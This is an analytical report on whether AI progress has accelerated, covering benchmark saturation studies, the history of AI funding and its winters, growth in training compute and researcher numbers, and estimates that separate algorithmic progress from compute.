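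*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) collected results for 3,765 tests of vision and language. There was enough data to sort 1,079 curves of the best score over time by shape. About 43% rose steadily, 35% rose early and then flattened, and 22% stayed flat before a sudden burst. The 35% is not a count of solved tests, because a curve can also flatten when researchers lose interest, and only half of the tests had results from three or more dates. Few of the tests predate 2013, so the data can't be used for a comparison with the 1990s.

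Deveci and Ataman studied 52 tests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used. At least one model had scored above 80% on 27 of them. Of the 25 unsolved tests, 15 dated from 2025 and eight from 2024. They see this as a rapid cycle of saturation, and the tests do seem to have been solved quickly. But the pattern doesn't show that tests are being solved sooner than they used to be. If every test had always taken exactly two years to solve, the unsolved tests in any year would all be less than two years old.

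Akhtar and colleagues have the most careful definition of saturation. They take the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a test, divide it by the margin of error for such a gap, and call the result R. Their saturation index is

e^(−R²)

which approaches 1 as the top five become impossible to tell apart. By this measure 29 of 60 language tests were saturated, with an index of at least 0.7. The share was 42.9% for tests up to two years old and 54.5% for those over five years old, a difference that could easily be chance. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference either, but only four of the tests did so.

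The count of 29 could easily change with how the index counts questions. To stop huge tests from dominating, the index uses the square root of the number of questions, so it treats a test of 400 questions as if it had 20. If the best model gets 92% and the fifth 90%, the margin is then 9 points and the index is 0.95. With all 400 questions counted, the margin is 2 points and the index is 0.38, which is too low to count as saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every question, only 18% of the tests stayed in the same category, out of five, although the ranking hardly changed.

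The finding that many recent tests are already saturated supports the idea that AI can now saturate a test within two years. It can't show how much sooner that is than in earlier decades, because the oldest test in the sample was under ten years old and tests that people had abandoned before 2022 had little chance of being included.

### From beginner to champion

AI Impacts measured how long AI took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best humans. This measure depends less on when somebody published a test. The dates below come from its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and companion pages on draughts, Go and image recognition, and from Korzekwa (2020) for the computer game StarCraft.

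| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (strong professional) | About 20 |

ImageNet is the exception, but its human performance range is based only on five untrained volunteers at the low end and one trained annotator at the high end. AI progressed more slowly on another image task, diagnosing the eye disease diabetic retinopathy. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* estimates that AI took about ten years to match specialists, but the dates it gives span twenty years, from 1996 to 2016, and the first program was already just below expert level.

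Chess took so long because human skill at the game varies widely. Programs' ratings rose from about 800 to 2,902, an average of 43 points a year, which is close to their usual pace.

Sorting the tasks by starting date makes recent progress look faster than it was. These pages date from 2020, so a crossing that began in 2012 could appear only if it took eight years or less. Sorting by finishing date has the opposite bias, because AI research was only about forty years old in 1994, so a crossing that ended then could not have taken longer than that. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, which tried to repeat the exercise, also reports that some programs never played beginners.

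Language models have since gone from non-expert to expert scores much faster on one test, GPQA. People with doctorates in other subjects scored about 34% on it, even with web search. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reproduces a chart from the International AI Safety Report in which models went from 33% to the experts' 70% within 15 months. This is better evidence of fast recent progress than the short time GPQA remained a useful test, because the two human scores show how much AI had to improve. But GPQA is only one multiple-choice test, and nobody knows how the gap between those scores compares with the gap between a beginner and a champion at chess.

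Test lifetimes therefore support only the claim that once AI begins to make progress on a hard written test, it now often needs just a year or two to solve it. They can't show whether AI is improving twice or twenty times as fast as in the 1990s. Researchers would need scores for old and new systems on a common scale to measure that, but the tests that can still distinguish the best models keep changing.

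## How much more money, computing and labour goes into AI?

After adjusting for inflation, investors now put more than a hundred times as much money into AI companies each year as firms spent on expert systems at the height of the 1980s boom. The computing power used to train leading AI systems has grown far more, and its growth sped up around 2010. The number of researchers has risen too, but records are poor, and their number may have grown just as fast in the 1970s.

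Dollar amounts from different decades need a common unit, so the figures below are converted with the US consumer price index:

amount in 2025 dollars = original amount × (index in 2025 ÷ index in the original year)

The price index was about 108 in 1985 and 322 in 2025, so one 1985 dollar counts as about three 2025 dollars. Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources dedicated to its development* uses the same index and explains its main weakness, which is that no index tracks the prices of what AI developers buy. The adjusted figures therefore show what else the money could have bought, not how much AI it paid for. Computing has become far cheaper since 1985, so a dollar spent on it now buys much more than the adjusted figures suggest.

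### The cuts of the 1970s

AI research cost little at first. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500, or about $90,000 in 2025 dollars, for the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that launched the field. The US military's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), was the main American funder from the 1960s to the 1990s. For example, it funded MIT's Project MAC, which spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI. The AI share was roughly $8 million a year in 2025 dollars.

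A few laboratories relied on a few officials for funding, which made their budgets easy to cut. An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply, and popular histories usually date the first one from 1974 to 1980. They often blame the Lighthill report, a very critical assessment of AI research that Britain's Science Research Council published in 1973. The council had commissioned it from James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field. He opposed funding ambitious work that tried to combine industrial automation and the study of the brain into a single science of machine intelligence.

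According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council said it chose an outsider, Lighthill, to get an unbiased view. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, went through Lighthill's papers and found that the council had steered him from the start. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, arguing that the council wanted a justification for withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh. If he is right, the British cuts are weak evidence that AI research had stalled.

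American funding tightened at about the same time, but Haigh doubts that Lighthill had much to do with it. Congress, worried about military influence over universities, restricted the agency to research with a direct military use. In 1974 the agency cancelled a speech-recognition contract at Carnegie Mellon University worth $3 million a year, or about $20 million in 2025 dollars.

The field as a whole kept growing. SIGART, the AI group within the main American society for computer scientists, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The cuts fell mostly on a few elite laboratories, whose members later wrote many of the field's memoirs.

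### The boom and bust of the 1980s

Japan's government started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers designed for logical reasoning. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts its cost at ¥54.15 billion, or $417 million, and its staff at around 100 young engineers. The IPSJ Computer Museum gives almost the same cost over 11 years. Much of the work went into hardware, including a machine with 512 processors. The dollar figure assumes 130 yen to the dollar, but the rate was about 240 in the early 1980s, so the dollar cost looked lower then.

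The United States responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* describes it as a ten-year, billion-dollar programme that paid for new chips and computer designs as well as robotic vehicles, battle-management software and an automated assistant for pilots. So only part of the money went to AI in the narrow sense.

Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Cyc, the attempt to write down common sense, had 400 researchers and more than $500 million from an industrial consortium. That figure is surprisingly large, since it would make Cyc more expensive than the whole Fifth Generation project, and it may describe the consortium's wider budget.

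Companies spent more than these governments did. Senator cites estimates of about $1 billion for investment in expert systems in 1985 alone, or $3 billion in 2025 dollars. Most of it went to companies' own AI departments, and the rest supported firms that sold software, consulting and Lisp machines, expensive workstations built to run AI programs.

The market began to collapse in 1987. Ordinary workstations had become as fast as Lisp machines and cost much less, and an industry worth about half a billion dollars disappeared in roughly a year. Buyers of expert systems also had to hire new experts to maintain them. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. None of the four best-known expert-system companies has survived. DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and shifted its computing money towards high-speed numerical work.

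It is hard to tell how far total funding fell, because there are no good yearly figures for the 1990s. Some projects continued under other names, and companies sold rule-based software as "business logic". The decline also wasn't worldwide, since funding in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### Investment since 2013

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives yearly figures for the deep learning era. Its broadest measure, global corporate investment, rose from $14.6 billion in 2013 to $581.7 billion in 2025. That is a 40-fold increase in ordinary dollars. After inflation, it is a 29-fold increase, or a doubling about every two and a half years.

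This measure combines private investment, mergers and acquisitions, purchases of minority stakes, and public share offerings. Purchases of existing companies made up $214 billion of the 2025 total, but that money mostly goes to the previous owners and need not fund new research. Private investment, which AI companies raise from venture capitalists and similar backers, is closer to new funding. It came to $344.7 billion in 2025, about 115 times the estimate for expert systems in 1985. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round that March was about 13 times the 1985 estimate.

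The ratio of 115 is rough. The 1985 estimate includes what ordinary companies spent on their own AI departments, which the 2025 figure leaves out. The 2025 figure covers all AI companies, including many that only apply existing models. Even so, no reasonable change of definition would eliminate a hundredfold difference.

Government money has grown much less. Stanford HAI puts American public contracts and grants for AI at $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, or around $2 billion a year in 2025 dollars. That is about seven times the yearly budget of Strategic Computing. Total government funding probably grew by less than that, since Strategic Computing was only one programme.

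| Money | Period | Original amount | Per year, in 2025 dollars | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project MAC's AI work | 1960s | About $0.8 million a year | $8 million | One project at MIT |
| Fifth Generation | 1982–1992 | $417 million | $110 million | Hardware and software for logical reasoning |
| Strategic Computing | 1983–1993 | $1 billion | $270 million | Chips, computers, AI and military systems |
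| Expert systems | 1985 | About $1 billion | $3 billion | Companies' investment, much of it in-house |
| US public contracts and grants | 2013–2024 | $20.4 billion | About $2 billion | All AI-related awards |
| Corporate investment | 2013 | $14.6 billion | $20 billion | Private investment, acquisitions, minority stakes, share offerings |
| Corporate investment | 2025 | $581.7 billion | $582 billion | The same |
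| Private investment | 2025 | $344.7 billion | $345 billion | Money raised by AI companies |

### Why data-centre spending is not research funding

The largest sums in AI today are capital spending, which is spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings and computers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts AI capital spending at nearly $1 trillion a year, almost three times private investment in AI in 2025. Stanford HAI reports that yearly capital spending by five of the largest data-centre builders, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, has more than doubled since ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

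These sums are not comparable with the budget of a research programme like the Fifth Generation, because only part of the money goes to research in any one year. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on chips that last five years, and uses them half the time for research and half the time to answer customers' questions. Its research then uses up about $1 billion worth of chips a year, a tenth of the original spending.

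That example is fairly realistic. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on computing in 2025, split almost equally between research and development and running its models for users. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on the same activities. These figures understate research computing across the industry, because Alphabet and Meta also do AI research on their own machines. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic's combined $23.1 billion tripled in 2026, it would still be less than a tenth of AI capital spending. Epoch AI likewise concludes that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading labs.

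Adding capital spending to private investment would also count some money twice. When investors give a lab $10 billion, the lab may use it to rent computers from Microsoft, and Microsoft may use the rent to build another data centre.

### What investors expect

Investment reflects what people expect from AI as well as what AI can already do. An investor who thinks a company has a probability p of ending up worth V should pay at most about p × V for it. If good publicity increases p from 1% to 2%, the company can raise twice as much money without any improvement in its technology.

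Expert systems attracted $1 billion in 1985, two years before their market collapsed. Governments also spent money because they feared their rivals. Stanford professor Edward Feigenbaum, who had founded several expert-system companies, campaigned for American funding by warning that Japan would take over computing as it had taken over television manufacturing.

Investment in AI can fall while the technology improves, so it can be a misleading measure of progress. Corporate investment fell from $361 billion in 2021 to $201 billion in 2023, a drop of half after inflation, even though ChatGPT came out in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023. Higher interest rates probably explain much of the fall, since they make investors less willing to wait for distant profits.

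Money does reflect some real achievement. By early 2026, OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $25 billion and Anthropic's about $19 billion, far more than any expert-system company ever earned. But revenue also depends on what customers hope a product will do, at least until they have used it for a while.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a better measure than money for comparing eras, because an operation in 1960 is much the same as one today, and compute needs no adjustment for inflation.

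Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated it for 121 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training compute, C:

log₁₀ C = a + b × t

where t is time in years. A quantity doubles when its base-10 logarithm rises by 0.301, so the doubling time in months is 12 × 0.301 ÷ b. Before 2010, b was about 0.17, which gives a doubling time of 21 months. From 2010 to 2022 it was about 0.63 for most systems, which gives just under six months.

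The earlier doubling time could be anywhere from 17 to 29 months, partly because only 19 of the systems date from before 2010. The later one could be anywhere from 4 to 9 months. But the two ranges are far apart, so the change in slope is very unlikely to be noise.

The trend line rose by a factor of about seven billion in the 58 years before 2010. At the later rate, the same increase would take less than 16 years.

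Sevilla and colleagues found no visible jump in training compute at the transition, so in the terms used earlier, the change was in slope, not level. Starting the second trend line in 2010 rather than 2012 makes almost no difference.

There may have been a jump a few years later. From late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, large companies trained some systems with roughly a hundred times as much compute as the rest. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, a hundredfold lead equals about three years of progress, well below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial jump. Compute for these large systems then seemed to grow more slowly, doubling every ten months, though there were only 16 of them. Sevilla and colleagues admit that they first picked out the large systems by intuition and justified the choice afterwards. A single trend fitted to all the systems since 2010 still gives a doubling time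 of 5.6 months.

Earlier estimates varied much more. One well-known analysis by OpenAI researchers found that compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, but it covered only 15 systems. Another concluded that growth had nearly stopped after 2018, because GPT-3 in 2020 needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Both mixed the very large systems with ordinary ones, so a few unusual projects could change the result.

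The pace since then has been about the same. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (with a range of four- to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. It also estimates that Grok 4, the largest training run known by mid-2026, used 5 × 10²⁶ operations. These figures cover only the largest language models, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but they show no sign of a second break since 2010.

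Developers now pay for the growth in training compute mostly with larger budgets. Until 2010, training compute grew about as fast as chips improved, so a laboratory could keep up with the trend on a nearly constant budget. Now the computing performance a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year, while the cost of training a leading model grows 3.5-fold. Together, these increase training compute about 5.2-fold a year, which is close to the observed growth. On a logarithmic scale, larger budgets account for roughly three quarters of the increase and cheaper computing for the rest.

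This kind of growth is harder to sustain. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer every year, so the hardware each one needs grows about 3.6-fold a year. But the total capacity of newly sold AI chips has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The largest training runs must therefore take up a rising share of the world's chips. Epoch AI also expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months no longer make economic sense. Developers would then have to add chips even faster to keep up the trend.

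### Researchers, conferences and papers

Labour is the hardest input to measure, since nobody has counted AI researchers in the same way across all these decades.

The field grew quickly at first. About ten people founded it at Dartmouth in 1956, and nearly 1,000 registered for its main international conference in 1977, a doubling about every three years. SIGART's membership grew at a similar pace between 1973 and 1978. The supply of possible recruits also grew. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 a decade later.

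Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a sharp fall after that, a low point around 1999 and a full recovery only in the early 2010s. By this measure, the field had no net growth for about 25 years.

Conference attendance in the 1980s probably overstated the research effort. People with a few months of AI experience could get well-paid jobs, and the annual American conference had begun to resemble a trade show. Many of those who left after 1986 may never have done research.

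Later figures have the opposite problem, because many people whose work now counts as AI avoided the name. IBM didn't consider its statistical speech group's work to be AI. Neural-network researchers had their own conference from 1987, which by the 2010s was much larger than the main American AI meeting. When the chair of Europe's leading AI conference invited machine-learning specialists onto its programme committee in 2011, few were interested. The number of people working on what would become modern AI therefore fell less than attendance did, and may not have fallen at all.

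Counts of papers give different growth rates for the field. The 32-fold rise in arXiv's machine-learning papers between 2009 and 2018 means they doubled about every 22 months. Our World in Data reported in 2023 that the number of AI publications had only doubled in a decade. Part of the gap arises because researchers were moving to arXiv, so its count rose faster than research did. Broader counts are also flawed because they include much work that was never central to the field. The true rate is probably between the two.

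The AI workforce has almost certainly grown more slowly than investment. When investment surges, companies compete for a limited number of specialists, so part of the new money goes into higher pay instead of more research. This happened in the 1980s, when a shortage of AI specialists pushed up wages.

### Growth rates by era

The eras below follow the changes of method, so they overlap slightly. All the money is in constant dollars.

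| Input | Rule-based AI, to the late 1980s | Statistical learning, to about 2010 | Deep learning, since about 2010 | Slope change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment by companies and investors | Rose to $3 billion a year by 1985 | Doubled about every 10 years from 1985 to 2013, despite a crash | Doubled every 2.5 years from 2013 to 2025 | Yes, by the mid-2010s |
| Training compute | Doubled every 21 months | Same trend | Doubled every 5 to 6 months | Yes, around 2010 |
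| Members and conference attendance | Doubled every 3 to 4 years in the 1970s | No net growth from 1986 to the early 2010s | Growing, at an uncertain rate | Yes, in the early 2010s, but only compared with the preceding slump |
| Papers | No comparable count | No comparable count | Doubled every 2 to 10 years, depending on the source | Unclear |

Training compute shows the clearest change in growth rate. The rate more than tripled around 2010, about when speech and image recognition began to improve faster, but the timing alone doesn't show that the extra computing caused those improvements.

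It is much less certain when growth in investment sped up. The ten-year figure comes from comparing the 1985 estimate with the first AI Index figure, and the two don't measure quite the same thing. Investment must have fallen and recovered in between, so its growth could have sped up at any time from the late 1990s onwards. Corporate investment rose by 130% in 2025, but it had also more than doubled in 2020, and by 2023 it had fallen below its 2020 level.

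Whether the AI workforce is growing faster than in the past depends on the period used for comparison. Conference attendance began to set new records in the 2010s after 25 years without any, which looks like a break. But recent growth may not be unusual compared with the 1970s, when SIGART's membership almost tripled in five years.

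## Did bigger inputs or better methods cause the faster progress?

Bigger inputs and better methods both caused the faster progress, and each made the other more valuable. According to the main statistical study of language models since about 2012, more than half of the improvement came from larger models, more data and the computing to train them. But older methods would have gained far less from the same computing, so part of the improvement from bigger inputs also depended on the change of method.

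### Progress per unit of effort

A technology can improve faster because more people work on it or because each of them achieves more. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, express this as

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Research effort is usually measured by the number of researchers. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by that number, so the growth rate equals effort times productivity by definition.

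Suppose 1,000 researchers improve a technology by 10% a year, and later 100,000 researchers improve it by 30% a year. The number of researchers has risen a hundredfold but the rate of improvement has only tripled, so research productivity (improvement per researcher) has fallen to 3% of its old level. People who use the technology would still notice that it was improving faster.

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but by 2017 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Economic growth fell by less than half.

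Speech recognition probably followed the same pattern, since it improved about as fast after 2011 as in the late 1990s. The later teams had far more computing power and probably more people, so they made less progress per unit of effort.

Research productivity can fall without researchers or their methods getting worse, because the easiest improvements tend to come first. Bloom and colleagues suggest that a sharp rise in effort may itself lower productivity by using these up sooner.

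Research effort is also harder to define in AI than in most fields. Bloom and colleagues measure it as a number of researchers, which they calculate by dividing research spending by the average earnings of college-educated men. AI labs spend much of their research money on computing, which keeps getting cheaper, so this method would understate how much their effort has grown.

### The case that computing set the pace

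Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI had "marked time" for thirty years because the computers it used had not become faster. General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second).

Computing became cheaper between the 1960s and the 1980s, but AI programs gained little speed because researchers' hardware budgets also fell. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) reports that AI researchers used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. After 1990, budgets had little room left to fall, so cheaper computing made AI programs faster. They reached 30 million instructions per second (MIPS) by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

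Moravec also thought that computer speed determined which method worked best. At 1 MIPS, carefully hand-written programs beat everything else. When common computers reached 10 MIPS in the late 1980s, good programs for reading printed text appeared, but they still used feature detectors designed by people. Programs that could learn new typefaces from examples came only after 100 MIPS. If he was right, the move from rules to learning resulted from more computing power.

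His best evidence was chess. Computer makers lent chess programmers their fastest machines for the publicity, so the freeze didn't affect chess programs, which improved steadily throughout. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of an ordinary computer running at 3 million MIPS.

The freeze may be consistent with Sevilla and colleagues' finding that training compute doubled every 21 months before 2010, even though that rate implies a more than 100,000-fold increase between 1960 and 1990. Training compute also depends on how long a program runs. At 1 MIPS, a computer carries out a million instructions in a second and 2.6 trillion in a month, so researchers could have increased training compute enormously by running programs for longer. The milestone systems in that study may also have run on better machines than most.

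In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked why the AI field shouldn't then dismiss most of its researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec worked through the idea with a simple model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have fast enough hardware for human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with $10 million machines would have it in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. So even Moravec thought labour mattered, though he still considered computing the main limit at the time.

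Hanson also objected that Moravec had drawn his examples from chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting, which many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to depend on computing power. Those researchers had chosen problems where programs seemed to lack knowledge, which a faster processor doesn't supply. This was a good objection in 1998, but it is weaker now that language models absorb much of that knowledge from text when given enough computing power. People still have to provide the text.

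*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) extends Moravec's argument to seventy years of AI. Sutton finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech and vision. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but progress levels off and a more general method eventually overtakes theirs by using much more computing for search or learning. He treats deep learning in speech as the latest step in a direction the field was already taking.

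Sutton doesn't measure anything, and he picked four cases that fit his argument. Go fits less well than he suggests, because cheap computing helped little there until a new search method appeared in 2006.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also see continuity, but for a different reason. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) describes successive methods as steps on one "ladder of generality", each making it easier to get a computer to do something new. On this view, deep learning is a large step on a ladder that people were already climbing. According to a summary on the law-review site Jotwell, the climb requires slow changes across society that buying more chips alone can't speed up. If so, more computing power alone wouldn't have set the pace of progress.

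### The case that deep learning is different

Deep learning was more than a new way to use computing power, because in several fields the older methods didn't improve as much when researchers gave them the same resources. A faster computer would have run XCON's rules more quickly, but it wouldn't have added new ones. By Fortner's account, speech recognition stalled in the 2000s despite more data and faster machines.

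Bigger inputs also helped some earlier systems. Extra data helped IBM's 2004 speech recogniser and faster hardware helped chess programs for decades, but those gains were confined to particular fields.

Language models improve with scale much more predictably. Researchers measure a model's loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the words that actually come next. A widely used formula for the loss L is

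L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of connection weights in the network, and D is the amount of training text. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can predict every word. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. Developers can therefore estimate in advance how much the loss will fall if they increase N and D, whereas nobody could make such an estimate for an expert system.

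Karnofsky argued in 2016 that deep learning might also apply more widely than earlier methods. AI might need a separate insight for every ability, such as reading papers, designing experiments or handling objects, or a few broad methods might be enough for nearly all of them. He thought AI's past mostly fit the first possibility, but that deep learning was suggestive evidence for the second. For example, one system had reached roughly human level on many Atari video games without any tuning for individual games.

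Karnofsky called the question open and acknowledged that deep learning often fell well short of people on the newer tasks. Ten years later, the evidence is much stronger because transformers handle such varied tasks. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes this as a change from AI as an application to AI as a general-purpose technology.

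A method that serves many tasks also makes it harder to separate productivity from effort. Suppose 100 researchers are split evenly across ten tasks. If each task needs its own method, ten people work on each method. If all ten tasks share a method, a general improvement by any of the 100 can help with every task, so each task benefits from up to ten times as much effort with the same number of researchers. In the economists' equation, this would appear as higher research productivity for the field, but as greater effort for each task.

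### How fast do methods improve?

Algorithmic progress means getting the same performance from less compute or data. A method that reaches the same score as an older one with half the compute is twice as efficient.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier studies showing that methods were improving quickly long before deep learning. In one study, researchers tested programs that solve logic problems by finding a combination of true and false values that satisfies every condition. They ran 2019 programs on 1999 hardware, and programs from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of better methods helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

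Another study looked at linear programming, which finds the best way to divide limited resources, such as trucks among delivery routes. Between 1988 and 1995, successive versions of one program became more than 1,000 times faster, a doubling at least every 8.4 months. But a later comparison found only a ninefold gain from better methods between about 2001 and 2020, or a doubling every six years, which suggests that methods can improve in bursts.

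The same review covers two tests of how much better methods have improved neural networks. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit reader at its original size but trained it with modern techniques, and it made 60% fewer errors. OpenAI researchers found that training a network to match AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012.

For language models, Ho and colleagues collected results from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, all tested on standard collections of text. They then fitted a version of the loss formula in which better methods make a model behave as if it were larger:

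effective N = N × e^(k × years since the starting date)

They treated data the same way, with its own value of k. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, so it fell about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. The compute developers used grew about a millionfold over the same period. Multiplying the two gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, about 58% of that increase came from more computing and 42% from better methods.

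The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues didn't observe a saving anywhere near that large between any two models in their data. Newer models also tend to use both better methods and more compute, so it's hard to determine statistically which of them lowered the loss.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three other estimates, with similar halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, but argues that the similarity is misleading. Two are for the cost of training a model and the third is for the cost of running one, and these costs can fall for quite different reasons.

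### Two changes that matter more at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models, removed one modern technique at a time and measured how much more compute each model then needed. Most techniques saved less than half of the compute. The separate savings from all the changes since the LSTM multiply to a 21.7-fold gain, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain because some of the techniques overlap.

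The gain was much larger when Gundlach and colleagues compared methods at different scales. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extended both curves to the size of a typical notable model in 2023, which used about 1.3 × 10²² operations:

| Change | Compute saved at 2023 scale | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
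|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

The second row refers to a 2022 correction in how developers used extra computing power. They had been following a rule of putting most of it into larger models, but new experiments showed that they should increase training data at the same rate as model size.

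The advantage of a new method can grow even after researchers stop improving it. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.06) with an old method and C^(−0.09) with a new one, where C is training compute. The factor by which the new method reduces the compute needed is then proportional to

C^(1 − 0.06/0.09) = C^(1/3)

If the new method is ten times as efficient as the old one at one scale, it will be a hundred times as efficient with a thousand times more compute. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that compute for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, the new method's advantage over the old one would grow by 60% a year, even without new ideas.

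The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that save compute by using only part of the network for each word. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but it is always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so its measured rate of progress against them is zero.

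Small developers gained much less from the new methods than large developers did. At 10¹⁶ operations, which is tiny by current standards, better methods may have reduced the computation needed by only about 20-fold in total. Ten years of ordinary improvement in chips would give about a 32-fold gain.

These results rest on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the 2023 estimates are for runs about a million times larger than the smallest ones used to fit the curves. Few researchers have tried to make large LSTMs work well, so careful tuning might narrow the gap. But the improvements in the first two rows of the table accounted for most of the gain even when Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the curves 25% larger or smaller. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, which may reflect better data, techniques they didn't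 test or errors in either estimate.

### Can anyone separate method from input?

Only partly, because the value of a method depends on how much computing it has to work with. Suppose a program gets these scores:

| | Little computing | Much computing |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 10 | 14 |
| New method | 12 | 40 |

The score rose by 30 points in all. If the extra computing came first, it added 4 points and the new method then added 26. If the new method came first, it added 2 points and the extra computing then added 28. Neither order is more correct than the other.

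A common compromise, the Shapley value, averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. Here it attributes 16 points to computing and 14 to the method. Ho and colleagues applied it to pairs of language models and attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement to larger models and more data. By their estimate, better methods accounted for 41% of the progress from a simple 2012 network to a 2016 LSTM, but only 7% from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3.

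That 7% probably understates the transformer's contribution. Ho and colleagues' preferred formula assumes that every kind of network benefits equally from scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that transformers benefit more than LSTMs, some of the progress that the formula attributes to computing also depended on the transformer, which was introduced in 2017.

Data is even harder to classify, because more text is clearly an input but a better way of choosing text is closer to a method. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared improvements in models and in public datasets since 2019. The dataset for GPT-2 contained about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, developers could use text from the whole internet and train a separate program to predict which pages would help a model most. Better data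 explains most of the progress from 2019 to 2024, and new model designs much less, on what Patel and Han call a naive reading of their results.

Ho and colleagues couldn't distinguish better data from methods that use data better, so their figure for algorithmic progress includes both. Beren, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, objects to calling everything that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic progress". The objection is fair, because developers who run out of good text can't necessarily make up for it with better methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that changing some of the assumptions behind such estimates could change them by almost a factor of ten.

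Training compute clearly began to grow faster around 2010, but the evidence that methods also began to improve faster is weaker. Ho and colleagues tested whether progress in language-model methods sped up at the start of any year from 2016 to 2020. They found a pronounced difference only for 2017 and concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though their data could have missed a modest one. Many more people were working on neural networks by 2023 than in 2012, so if methods did improve at a steady rate, the average researcher was contributing less to that improvement.

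## Has progress sped up again since 2022?

AI progress almost certainly sped up in 2024, at least in programming and mathematics. Language models have since improved about twice as fast as in the two years before, and the change came around when developers introduced reasoning models. Progress may have sped up again since late 2025, because AI now helps a great deal with AI research. The evidence for that comes mostly from one company, and much of it is secret.

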